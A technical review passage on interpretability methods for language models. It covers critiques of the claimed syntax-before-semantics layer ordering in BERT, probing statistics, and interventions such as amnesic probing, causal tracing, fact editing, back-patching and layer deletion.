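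The test examples also affect which layers appear useful for a task. De Vries and colleagues gave multilingual BERT and their Dutch model the same Dutch sentences, so different test data cannot explain why the useful layers came earlier in the multilingual model. When a comparison uses different languages, differences in the test data could explain such a result. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) showed in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* that the expected layer depends on how many tokens an example spans. By varying the mix of short and long examples, they could put seven tasks in 196 different orders in the same BERT model. Researchers should therefore check that the examples in each language span similar distances before attributing a difference in depth to the models.

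## Testing whether an ordering of tasks is real

The claim that BERT handles syntax before meaning rests mainly on two studies from 2019, in which researchers judged the order by inspecting their results. In 2022, Niu and colleagues ran statistical tests on the same results. They found that how closely the tasks followed the predicted order depended on the measure used to locate them in BERT's layers. A measure that ignores depth fitted that order nearly as well as the best measure did.

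### Correlations with the predicted order

Tenney and colleagues put all eight tasks in a pipeline order: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles and relations. They then calculated Pearson's correlation, $r$, between this order and each measure. An $r$ of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means none. The $p$-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this strong if the order and the measure were unrelated.

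| Measure on BERT-large | $r$ | $p$ | 95% interval for $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 | −0.50 to 0.84 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Unevenness of the gains across layers | −0.869 | 0.005 | −0.98 to −0.42 |

This report adds the intervals to the published figures, using a standard approximation, $\tanh(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-3})$, with $n = 8$ tasks. The intervals are wide because there are so few tasks.

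The expected layer follows the pipeline order closely, but the centre of gravity hardly does. Tenney and colleagues reported the same order for both measures, but only for five of the eight tasks. The other three explain part of the discrepancy. Two of them, proto-roles and relations, come last in the predicted order, but their mixing weights are nearly equal, which puts their centre of gravity near the middle of the network, so they could not have come last on this measure.

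The third row is the biggest problem for the pipeline account. Unevenness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a task's gains from an equal spread across layers, so shuffling the layers would not change it. Yet unevenness correlates with the pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer does. The data therefore cannot show whether later tasks in the pipeline happen deeper in BERT or are just more spread out.

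In this study, having a late expected layer is nearly the same as having gains spread over many layers. Niu and colleagues point out that the gains for every task are largest in one of the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks in layer 1. If every task starts early, a task can only get a late expected layer by continuing to improve over many layers. Equal gains at all 24 layers would give an expected layer of 12.5, even though the middle layers would contribute no more than the others.

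Niu and colleagues conclude that the expected layer is uninterpretable for the three most semantic tasks. It cannot be interpreted as a location for those tasks, but it still gives some information about order, because a task with a long tail of gains finishes later than one without.

They also propose a rival account that they consider equally consistent with the data. BERT might hold surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel stripes that run through all its layers, with the semantic stripe more evenly spread. In a strict pipeline, semantic processing starts after syntactic processing, whereas in parallel stripes they can start together. The large gains in the first four layers favour the stripes. However, shallow cues may produce those gains, and the network could still process harder examples in pipeline order. One test would be to repeat the measurement without the examples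 that can be solved from neighbouring words.

### Is it a fallacy to average layer numbers?

A layer number is a count of processing steps, so it is legitimate to average layer numbers, weighting each by the gain at that layer. Niu and colleagues go too far in calling this a statistical fallacy. They argue that layer numbers are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not a distance. The average is misleading only if someone reads it as an amount of processing, since one layer may do far more than another, or as a place where something happens.

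Suppose a model resolves 80 percent of the cases in task A at layer 1 and the rest at layer 10. The mean is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, although the model resolves no cases at layer 2 or 3. If it resolves every case of task B at layer 2, task A comes later by the mean (2.8 against 2) but earlier by the median (1 against 2). Task A also comes earlier if we replace each layer number with its base-2 logarithm before averaging (0.66 against 1). The order by mean therefore depends on how we space the layers.

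For other pairs of tasks it doesn't. Let $F(\ell)$ be the share of a task's total gain that is complete by layer $\ell$. If

$$F_A(\ell) \geq F_B(\ell) \quad \text{at every layer } \ell,$$

then A has the earlier mean, or at least an equal one, for any spacing that keeps the layers in order. In the example the condition fails, because A leads at layer 1 (80 percent against 0) and B leads at layer 2 (100 percent against 80). Checking whether the two curves cross would answer the objection for any pair of tasks.

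Niu and colleagues instead replaced each task's gains with their ranks and measured how steadily the gains shrink with depth. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares items two at a time. If $C$ pairs are in the expected order and $D$ pairs are reversed,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N_1 N_2}},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of pairs that are not tied on the first and second variable. A task whose gains shrink at every step gets 1, and later tasks should get lower values. Part of speech has the highest value, 0.659, and relations the lowest, 0.261. In between, the order is looser, and coreference (0.428) even comes out slightly earlier than constituents (0.413).

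These values correlate with the pipeline order at $r$ = −0.793 ($p$ = 0.02), so the trend holds without averaging layer numbers. Pearson's $r$ is an odd choice for this step because it treats the pipeline positions 1 to 8 as evenly spaced, the mistake that Niu and colleagues object to. Using Kendall's $\tau$ for this step too gives −0.64 ($p$ = 0.03), which leads to the same conclusion.

### Surface, syntax and meaning

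The other 2019 study, by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, mapped ten sentence tasks and led to the slogan about surface, syntax and meaning. Niu and colleagues assigned level 1 to the surface tasks, 2 to the syntactic tasks and 3 to the semantic tasks, then compared these levels with the tasks' peak layers. The ten tasks form 45 pairs, 31 of which combine tasks from different levels.

| Pairs of tasks | Expected order | Reversed | Same peak layer |
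|---|---|---|---|
| A surface task and any other | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| A syntactic and a semantic task | 8 | 3 | 4 |

For all ten tasks, $\tau = (24 - 3)/\sqrt{31 \times 40} = 0.596$. Without the two surface tasks, it falls to $(8 - 3)/\sqrt{15 \times 23} = 0.269$. The data support separating surface tasks from the rest, but give little support for separating syntax from meaning.

Niu and colleagues also tried assigning each task a different layer so as to maximize the product of the ten accuracies. The correlation was then 0.455 for all the tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks. The tense task moved from layer 9 to layer 5, which lowered its accuracy only slightly because accuracy on that task varies so little across layers.

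The result also depends on which tasks count as semantic. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that tense, subject number and object number are semantic properties, and Niu and colleagues agreed that they are arguably matters of grammar. Moving these three tasks to the syntactic group raises the correlation without surface tasks from 0.269 to 0.60 and leaves no reversed pairs. This fits the pipeline much better, but only two semantic tasks remain. Three of the 28 ways to pick two tasks out of eight agree with the predicted order this well, so chance alone would produce such a result about 11 percent of the time.

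### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues also designed a probe called GridLoc, whose layer weights, unlike the mixing weights of 2019, can differ from sentence to sentence. It has three steps:

1. At each layer, a recurrent network reads the token vectors and gives each token a weight $a_t^{(\ell)}$. The weighted sum of the vectors represents the sentence at that layer.
2. A second set of weights, $b^{(\ell)}$, combines the layers into a single vector. These weights also depend on the sentence.
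3. A small neural network predicts the label from the combined vector,

$$\tilde h = \sum_\ell b^{(\ell)} \sum_t a_t^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)}.$$

They trained GridLoc on BERT-base for the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds, and recorded the weights after each of 30 passes through the training data. This gave 600 measurements of the top-weighted layer for each task. The rank correlation between the top-weighted layer and the three levels was 0.503 for all ten tasks, but only 0.134 without the surface tasks. The peak layers showed a similar pattern.

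Niu and colleagues consider this result more robust because of the 600 measurements. These reduce the influence of any one seed, but successive passes of the same run are not independent, and the early ones come from a half-trained probe. In one run, the weights took about 15 passes to settle. The comparison also involves only ten tasks, and repeating it does not add more.

The preferred layer varied widely between sentences. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense, and was above one layer for six of the ten tasks. For detecting two swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another.

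The weights on tokens were much steadier. For most tasks, the probe gave the most weight to the same token at almost every layer, and that token made linguistic sense. It was the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for subject number, and the conjunction for swapped clauses.

Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that layer depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works. But some of the contrast comes from the tasks themselves. Tense is mostly visible on the verb, so the probe has one good token but many good layers, because residual connections keep similar information available in several of them. Tense has one of the flattest accuracy curves, and its preferred layer varies the most of any task. An unstable layer weight may therefore only mean that several layers work equally well.

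They also argue that attention weights like GridLoc's avoid overfitting because the probe does not optimize them as a target. But training adjusts these weights along with the rest of the probe to reduce the same errors, so they can overfit too.

The token positions were steady except for tree depth, where the probe attended to different kinds of words at different layers. On average, prepositions received the most attention at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues point out that these are all parts of speech, which a pipeline would handle in a single step.

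### Easy and hard examples

The mean of 2.8 in the 80–20 example depends on the test set as much as on the model. If half of the cases were hard, the same model would have a mean of 5.5. The mix of easy and hard cases can even reverse the order of two tasks, as in the following invented example, where task A resolves before task B for both kinds of case.

| | Easy cases resolve at | Hard cases resolve at | Share of easy cases | Mean layer |
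|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 10 | 20% | 8.2 |
| Task B | 2 | 11 | 80% | 3.8 |

Slobodkin and colleagues found such a reversal in BERT-base. They measured difficulty by context length, the distance between the first and last token that an example involves. For a named entity this is the length of the name, and for a dependency, the distance between the two words. They trained cumulative probes on seven of the tasks (all except part of speech, which involves one word at a time). They then sorted the test examples into bins by context length, such as 3 to 5 tokens, and calculated an expected layer for each bin.

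For four tasks (coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations), the expected layer rose as Slobodkin and colleagues included longer examples. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length bin. But when they compared only dependencies of 9 tokens or more with named entities of 3 to 5 tokens, the dependencies appeared to come later. A similar choice of examples reversed the order of semantic roles and constituents.

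To compare two tasks fairly, they borrowed a quantity from causal statistics called the natural direct effect. It asks how far apart the tasks would be if both had the same mix of lengths. If $E(c, t)$ is the expected layer of task $t$ for examples of length $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of that length in the first task's data,

$$\text{NDE} = \sum_c \big[E(c, t_2) - E(c, t_1)\big]\,P(c \mid t_1).$$

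This adjustment made the difference between one pair of tasks more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers, and removed 86 percent of the difference between another pair, or 0.73 layers. The result also depends on which mix of lengths is used, so Slobodkin and colleagues recommend showing the expected layer for each length separately when comparing several tasks.

Varying the mix for each task produced 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven tasks. The other 96 percent never occurred, even with extreme mixtures. Context length can reverse the order of some tasks, but it doesn't make the order arbitrary.

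Other kinds of difficulty need the same treatment. Li and Subramani found that probes identify a word's dictionary form less accurately in deeper layers, while their accuracy on its inflection does not fall. They accept that difficulty could explain part of this gap. Rare forms cause most of the errors in both tasks, and the dictionary-form task has far more possible answers. Difficulty explains the lower scores better than the decline, since the words are the same at every layer. But a small loss of information may also reduce accuracy more on a harder task. Comparing the tasks on frequent words only, with the same number of possible answers, would show how much of the decline remains.

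### Intrinsic dimension

Some researchers avoid the problem of choosing test examples for a task by looking for changes in the vectors themselves. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024). Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a small region of a layer's vectors. A curled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

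The estimate uses the distances between neighbouring points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance to a point's $k$-th nearest neighbour, then

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}.$$

The ratio is about 1.41 for $d = 2$ and 1.04 for $d = 20$, so ratios closer to 1 indicate a higher dimension.

Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors in five decoder models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. The inputs were 20-word passages from three collections of text. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four models it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B it peaked later, at layers 17 to 23. The dimension stayed low in every layer when the words were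 shuffled, and untrained models had no peak, so the peak reflects something the models learned about ordered text.

The researchers used probes to interpret the peak. Around its start, the probes became less accurate at recovering sentence length and the presence of particular words. Accuracy on one syntactic task (swapped words) and two semantic tasks (replaced words and swapped clauses) levelled off during the peak. In OPT, both the peak and the levelling off came later. This agrees with Niu and colleagues' finding that only the surface tasks are distinct from the rest. But the peak spans up to about 14 layers, so the syntactic and semantic tasks could still occur in some order within it.

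Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the model's average surprisal per token was 0.65 ($p$ = 0.01). The 15 data points come from only five models, each measured on three text collections, so the evidence is weaker than the $p$-value suggests.

Even without a task, the result depends on how one defines dimension. Li and Subramani counted how many directions account for most of the variation between vectors. This number fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, where Cheng and colleagues found a peak. Li and Subramani link the drop to a few coordinates with extremely large values. Such coordinates can account for most of the total variation even when the vectors differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

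### Tokens that behave like magnets

Penn, one of the three critics of 2022, has since returned to the question with other colleagues in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, which examines the lengths of vectors as well as their directions. For each token at a given layer, they calculate how closely its direction matches that of every other token in the passage, and test whether this predicts the other tokens' lengths. They call the token a repelling magnet if tokens that point the same way tend to be shorter, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be longer. The magnet's strength is $R^2$, the share of the variation in length that similarity in direction explains.

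In 100 English paragraphs and five models, from BERT to Llama3.2-3B, the repelling magnets in early layers were mostly function words such as "the" and "and". The correlation between a token's magnetism and its status as a function or content word reached 0.8 in early layers and declined in later ones. But function words are also the most common words in English, so the pattern may reflect frequency rather than grammar.

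The researchers then tested BERT after further training it either to tag parts of speech or to judge whether a text is positive or negative. They replaced strong magnets with zeros and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random tokens.

| Layer | Tokens removed | Tagging accuracy (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 74.0 | 77.9 |
| 1 | Repelling magnets | 6.8 | 61.1 |
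| 11 | Random | 94.9 | 91.0 |
| 11 | Attracting magnets | 94.9 | 76.3 |
| 12 | Random | 92.9 | 90.4 |
| 12 | Attracting magnets | 90.2 | 69.6 |

They conclude that early magnets matter more for syntax and late magnets more for meaning, which would restore support for the pipeline picture without relying on probes. The effect at layer 1 is very large, but the random tokens used for comparison match the magnets only in number. Removing function words from a sentence should harm tagging more than removing random words, whether or not the function words act as magnets. A better comparison would remove function words that are not strong magnets.

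Tagging accuracy at the late layers, 10 and 11, was exactly 94.90 percent whether the researchers removed magnets or random tokens. Tagging may no longer depend on these tokens at those layers, or the tagging model may have had hardly any strong attracting magnets there to remove. These tests included only one syntactic task and one semantic task, so they provide little evidence about syntax and meaning in general.

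### The training objective

All these studies took existing models as they were. de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained their own, so they could change the objective while keeping the data and the basic architecture the same. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch speech, two with each of three objectives:

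- Wav2Vec2 learns to pick out the correct version of a hidden stretch of sound from several alternatives.
- The first version of HuBERT learns to predict which group a hidden stretch belongs to, with groups based on simple acoustic features.
- The second version does the same with groups based on the vectors in layer 6 of the first.

One study measured nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax, in speech models that included Wav2Vec2 and two HuBERT models. In Wav2Vec2 and the first HuBERT, acoustic, phonetic and syllable structure peaked one after another, and most information about words and syntax peaked together at layer 7. In the second HuBERT, more abstract properties, such as meaning and syntax, peaked before speech sounds, syllables and word forms. Models trained with the same objective but different random seeds had very similar results, so chance differences in training are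 unlikely to explain why the order changed.

The order of peaks therefore depends on what the model is trained to predict, as well as on the structure of language. The second HuBERT is trained to predict groups that reflect speech sounds and syllables, so this information stays easy to read from its last layers. Information can peak in a late layer even if it has been present since a much earlier one, so the results don't show that the model processes syntax before speech sounds.

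### A checklist for claims about order

- Decide on the predicted order in advance, including which pipeline it comes from and which tasks count as syntactic. Reclassifying three tasks was enough to raise a correlation from 0.27 to 0.60.
- Train every probe with several random seeds and report how much the layer varies. Where possible, also compare models that differ only in their training seed.
- Give an interval for the difference between two tasks. To get one, draw sentences at random from the test set, with repetition, until the sample is as large as the original, and recalculate both locations. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95 percent of the differences form the interval. If it includes zero, the order is undecided.
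- Compare examples of matched difficulty, with similar context lengths, word frequencies and numbers of possible labels.
- Test several models and count each as one observation. In five of seven BERT models, the early layers contributed a larger share of the gains for a word's parent than for its grandparent, but seven coin tosses split at least that unevenly 45 percent of the time.
- Use rank statistics such as Kendall's $\tau$, and include enough tasks. Five tasks fall into a predicted order by chance once in 120 times, but three do so once in six, so a perfect ordering of three tasks in one model is weak evidence.

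## Testing whether the model uses the information at that layer

Probe scores cannot show whether a model relies on a property at a given layer, so researchers test this by changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on its output.

### Why a readable property may be unused

Residual connections may carry a property past the last component that uses it. The property may also be encoded in the vector of a token that no later layer uses for the prediction.

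A third possibility is that the model encodes the property in two forms and uses only one. Suppose two components of a vector, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and later layers use only $b$. A probe can predict grammatical number perfectly from $a$, yet setting $a$ to zero would not change the output. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, would call $a$ a spurious encoding and $b$ a functional one.

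Neuroscientists face similar questions. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on what "representation" means in several sciences, argues that information in a convenient format may not count as a representation if no other part of the system can access it.

### Harding's criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into three criteria. A model's vectors represent a property, relative to some task, if they meet all three:

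- **Information:** the vectors carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a vector can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

A probe that does well on held-out data satisfies the first criterion. To test the second, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the information about the property and leaves the vector otherwise unchanged. If the model uses the information, its performance should fall.

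Nobody knows exactly how later layers decode the property, so probes have to stand in for them. An intervention $a$ on a vector $h$ must make every successful and plausible probe $g$ less certain:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probe's prediction. For example, a probe that gives "plural" a probability of 95 percent has an entropy of 0.29 bits. If the intervention lowers the probability to 50 percent, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Which probes are plausible is an open question, but Harding suggests that they should be linear and no larger than necessary.

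Leaving the vector "otherwise unchanged" is also hard, because the same components encode many properties. Removing information about whether a noun is singular or plural might also disturb information about the sentence's structure, and either loss could make the model choose the wrong verb form.

The third criterion is meant to explain errors. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a vector can indicate the wrong part of speech and later layers use that information.

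*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general. It also argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and so should not be one of the criteria. But tying criteria to a task is useful for locating that task in a network. The next experiments show that the layer where BERT depends most on part of speech changes when the word it has to predict is hidden.

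### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by erasing a property from BERT-base and checking whether it still predicts words correctly:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from a layer's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the component that the probe relied on.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its component too. Repeat until a probe can do no more than one percentage point better than guessing the most common label.
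4. Run the rest of the model on the changed vectors and measure its predictions.

For a probe with two labels and a weight vector $\theta$, step 2 replaces a vector $r$ with

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta^{\top} r}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\,\theta.$$

If $\theta = (1, 1)$ and $r = (3, 1)$, then $r' = (1, -1)$. The weighted sum $\theta^{\top} r'$ is 0, so this probe no longer gets any information from the vector. The repetition is necessary because another direction may encode the same property, as $b$ does in the earlier example.

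Erasing a property can also remove other information, so Elazar and colleagues use two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second gives the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrains its output layer, to check whether losing that property explains the damage.

The table shows the results of erasing six properties from the top layer when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Without erasure, BERT predicted the word correctly 94 percent of the time. Each vector has 768 dimensions.

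| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
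| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries can be read at this layer, but the model does not use them there. A probe finds the start of a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer, and erasing the phrase-boundary information does no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy has almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure (−0.09), although six properties are too few to establish much.

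The evidence that BERT uses the information is strongest for the 12 broad parts of speech. Erasing them lowers performance by 32 points, compared with 4 for erasing random directions, and giving the labels back fully restores it. As expected, when BERT had to predict hidden words after part of speech was erased, it replaced many function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency relations matter for word prediction, but their controls give weak support for this. Erasing these relations removes almost the whole vector, and removing random directions does nearly as much damage. With hidden words, accuracy fell to 4.7 percent in both cases, so the comparison gives no evidence about whether the model uses these relations.

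### Erasure at each layer

To find where BERT uses a property, Elazar and colleagues erased it at one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. When words were hidden, erasing the broad parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, but probes could read these parts of speech accurately only towards the top. Entity types mattered most at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore have finished using phrase boundaries before the top layer, which would explain why erasing them there was harmless.

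With visible words, the same part-of-speech information mattered most at layer 11, where erasing it caused a 41-point drop. A probe could read it with more than 80 percent accuracy at every layer. Tenney and colleagues had placed part of speech first in BERT's order of tasks, so Elazar and colleagues see the layer 11 result as conflicting with the pipeline account.

Damage from erasure at layer 11 shows only that the last layer depends on the information in those vectors. An earlier layer could have produced that information, so the damage doesn't support their further claim that erasure shows which layers are responsible for processing a property.

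Later layers can also rebuild what the researchers erased. When the words were visible, erasing a property in one of the first seven layers left probes on later layers 6 to 13 points below their normal scores. Erasing it in a higher layer lowered the scores by 17 to 46 points. Some of this recovery is possible because the method removes only linearly readable information, and later layers can make the remaining information linearly readable. The smaller effect of early erasure may therefore mean that BERT had enough layers left to recover the property, not that the early layers made no use of it.

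### Following number from a noun to its verb

Lasri and colleagues chose a task that requires grammatical number, the property they erased. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", they hid "goes" and checked whether BERT-base gave it a higher probability than "go". To succeed, BERT has to take the number from "boy", not from the nearer noun "keys".

A linear probe could detect the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including layer 0. At the position of the hidden verb, it detected nothing at layer 0 and then more over the first seven layers. These results suggest that number information moves from the noun to the verb, but they don't show which information BERT uses or when the noun stops mattering.

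The researchers therefore erased number separately at the two positions. Erasure reduced accuracy only up to layer 8 at the noun and only after about layer 9 at the hidden verb. Once the verb's position has the information, BERT no longer depends on it at the noun, even though a probe can still detect it there. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8, but say that their method cannot identify the exact layers.

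They also checked whether erasure simply damages the vectors. Removing directions learned from verbs did little harm when applied to nouns, as did removing directions learned from nouns when applied to verbs. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation and shows that BERT uses different directions for the number of nouns and verbs. A probe trained on both kinds of word could read number from either, but its success would not reveal this difference.

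In a second intervention, the researchers traced how information travels from the noun to the verb by blocking attention in a range of layers. Blocking it in any single layer had almost no effect. Blocking only the verb's direct attention to the noun caused a loss of about 10 points at most, and blocking it in layers 6 to 10 alone produced most of that loss. When no token could attend to the noun, the loss reached about 40 points, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words, over several layers.

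### Swapping in activations and editing facts

Erasure removes a property, whereas activation swapping replaces a vector with the vector from another run of the model. One version, causal tracing, looks for the layers that carry a fact:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that it no longer predicts "Seattle".
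3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved vectors at one token and a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

In this example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.50, the tracing effect would be

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.54.$$

A large effect shows that the restored vectors are sufficient to bring back much of the answer in an otherwise damaged run, although they may not be necessary in a normal run.

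Researchers had used causal tracing to choose where to edit facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits succeeded more often at layers with larger tracing effects. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at several layers with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in a feed-forward network.

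Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all the tested layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Combining the two explained only 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

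These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7 percent probably comes from the failures at the last layer. Other editing methods and goals are a better test. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing was most strongly linked to editing success when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is also the situation in causal tracing.

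Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Tracing shows where the existing fact is in the vectors, while an edit shows where a change to the weights can produce a different answer. A successful edit at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

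### The order of steps in a two-step question

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used activation swapping to find the layer where each answer appears. They took a vector from one layer's processing of this prompt and inserted it into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector encodes. If the resulting text named John Lennon, they counted the first step as solved at that layer.

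They built 82,020 questions and excluded those a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". They looked for Lennon at the last token of "Imagine" and for Ono at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer where each first appeared for questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Number of layers | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
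| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The order is the same in all six models, which is good evidence for two successive steps. The route between them is less certain. If the second step used Lennon's identity at the prompt's last token, Lennon should appear there before Ono. In three of the Llama models, he appeared there later on average, by up to 4.5 layers. This does not rule out the proposed route, because the method found Lennon at the last token in fewer than half of the cases, so the averages cover different sets of questions.

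Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model answered wrongly even though it could answer each step separately. They suspected that the model sometimes solved the first step too late, after the layers that held the knowledge needed for the second step. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the model from there. This method, called back-patching, gives the model a second pass through some of its layers.

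For 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, back-patching between at least one pair of layers gave the right answer. This is an upper limit, because a question counted as fixed if any pair worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. Back-patching unrelated vectors the same number of times would show how many successes were due to chance. In Llama 3 8B, the first step came three layers later in failed questions than in correctly answered ones, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it came slightly earlier, so failures did not always involve a late first step.

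### Deleting and reordering layers

Researchers can also intervene on a whole layer. Let $h$ be the vector that enters two neighbouring layers, A and B, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be what each adds to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the results are:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| None | $h + r_A(h) + r_B\big(h + r_A(h)\big)$ |
| Swap A and B | $h + r_B(h) + r_A\big(h + r_B(h)\big)$ |
| Delete A | $h + r_B(h)$ |

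If neither layer A nor layer B depends much on what the other adds, swapping them makes little difference, but deleting A still removes A's own contribution. If B needs A's result, as a parser needs part-of-speech tags, both swapping the layers and deleting A should harm performance.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and report that the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy. Swapping neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely affected predictions.

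Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages:

1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The next layers build up features of the text, and probe accuracy rises.
3. From about the middle, the model turns these features into candidate next words.
4. The last layers sharpen the choice.

Swapping neighbouring middle layers has little effect, which is evidence against a pipeline in which each layer needs the result of the one just below it. The result is still consistent with steps that lie several layers apart, such as those in the two-step questions, because swapping neighbours mostly preserves their order.

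Averages over ordinary text can also hide a layer's importance for a particular task. If only 2 percent of predictions depend on resolving a pronoun, a deletion that makes all of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by just 2 percentage points. Deleting the first layer has a large effect, which shows that the model depends on that layer but doesn't identify the tasks it performs, because every later layer then receives vectors unlike those it received in training.

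### Punctuation in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, compared three small models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Gemma (2 billion). They trained each to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. They then made two opposite changes at each layer:

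- To test whether punctuation is necessary, they set the vectors of full stops and question marks to zero.
- To test whether it is sufficient, they set all the other vectors to zero.

The second test is useful because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing component, which makes the component look unnecessary.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in DeepSeek, and none in Gemma, although punctuation alone was sufficient in three of Gemma's layers. Models that perform the same task with similar accuracy (93 to 96 percent here) can therefore differ greatly in the layers where they depend on a token.

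The researchers suggest that GPT-2 gathers information at punctuation marks because it is small and handles only short texts. The question mark's position may also matter, because it is the last token in the example, and models of this kind usually produce their answer at the last token. If so, the question mark's importance in GPT-2's last five layers may have little to do with punctuation, and the models could differ partly because their answers come from different tokens.

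Zeroing also creates unnatural inputs. In layer 4 of GPT-2, keeping only the question mark gave high accuracy, but keeping everything except the full stops gave low accuracy. The first result therefore does not show that the model normally relies on the question mark alone.

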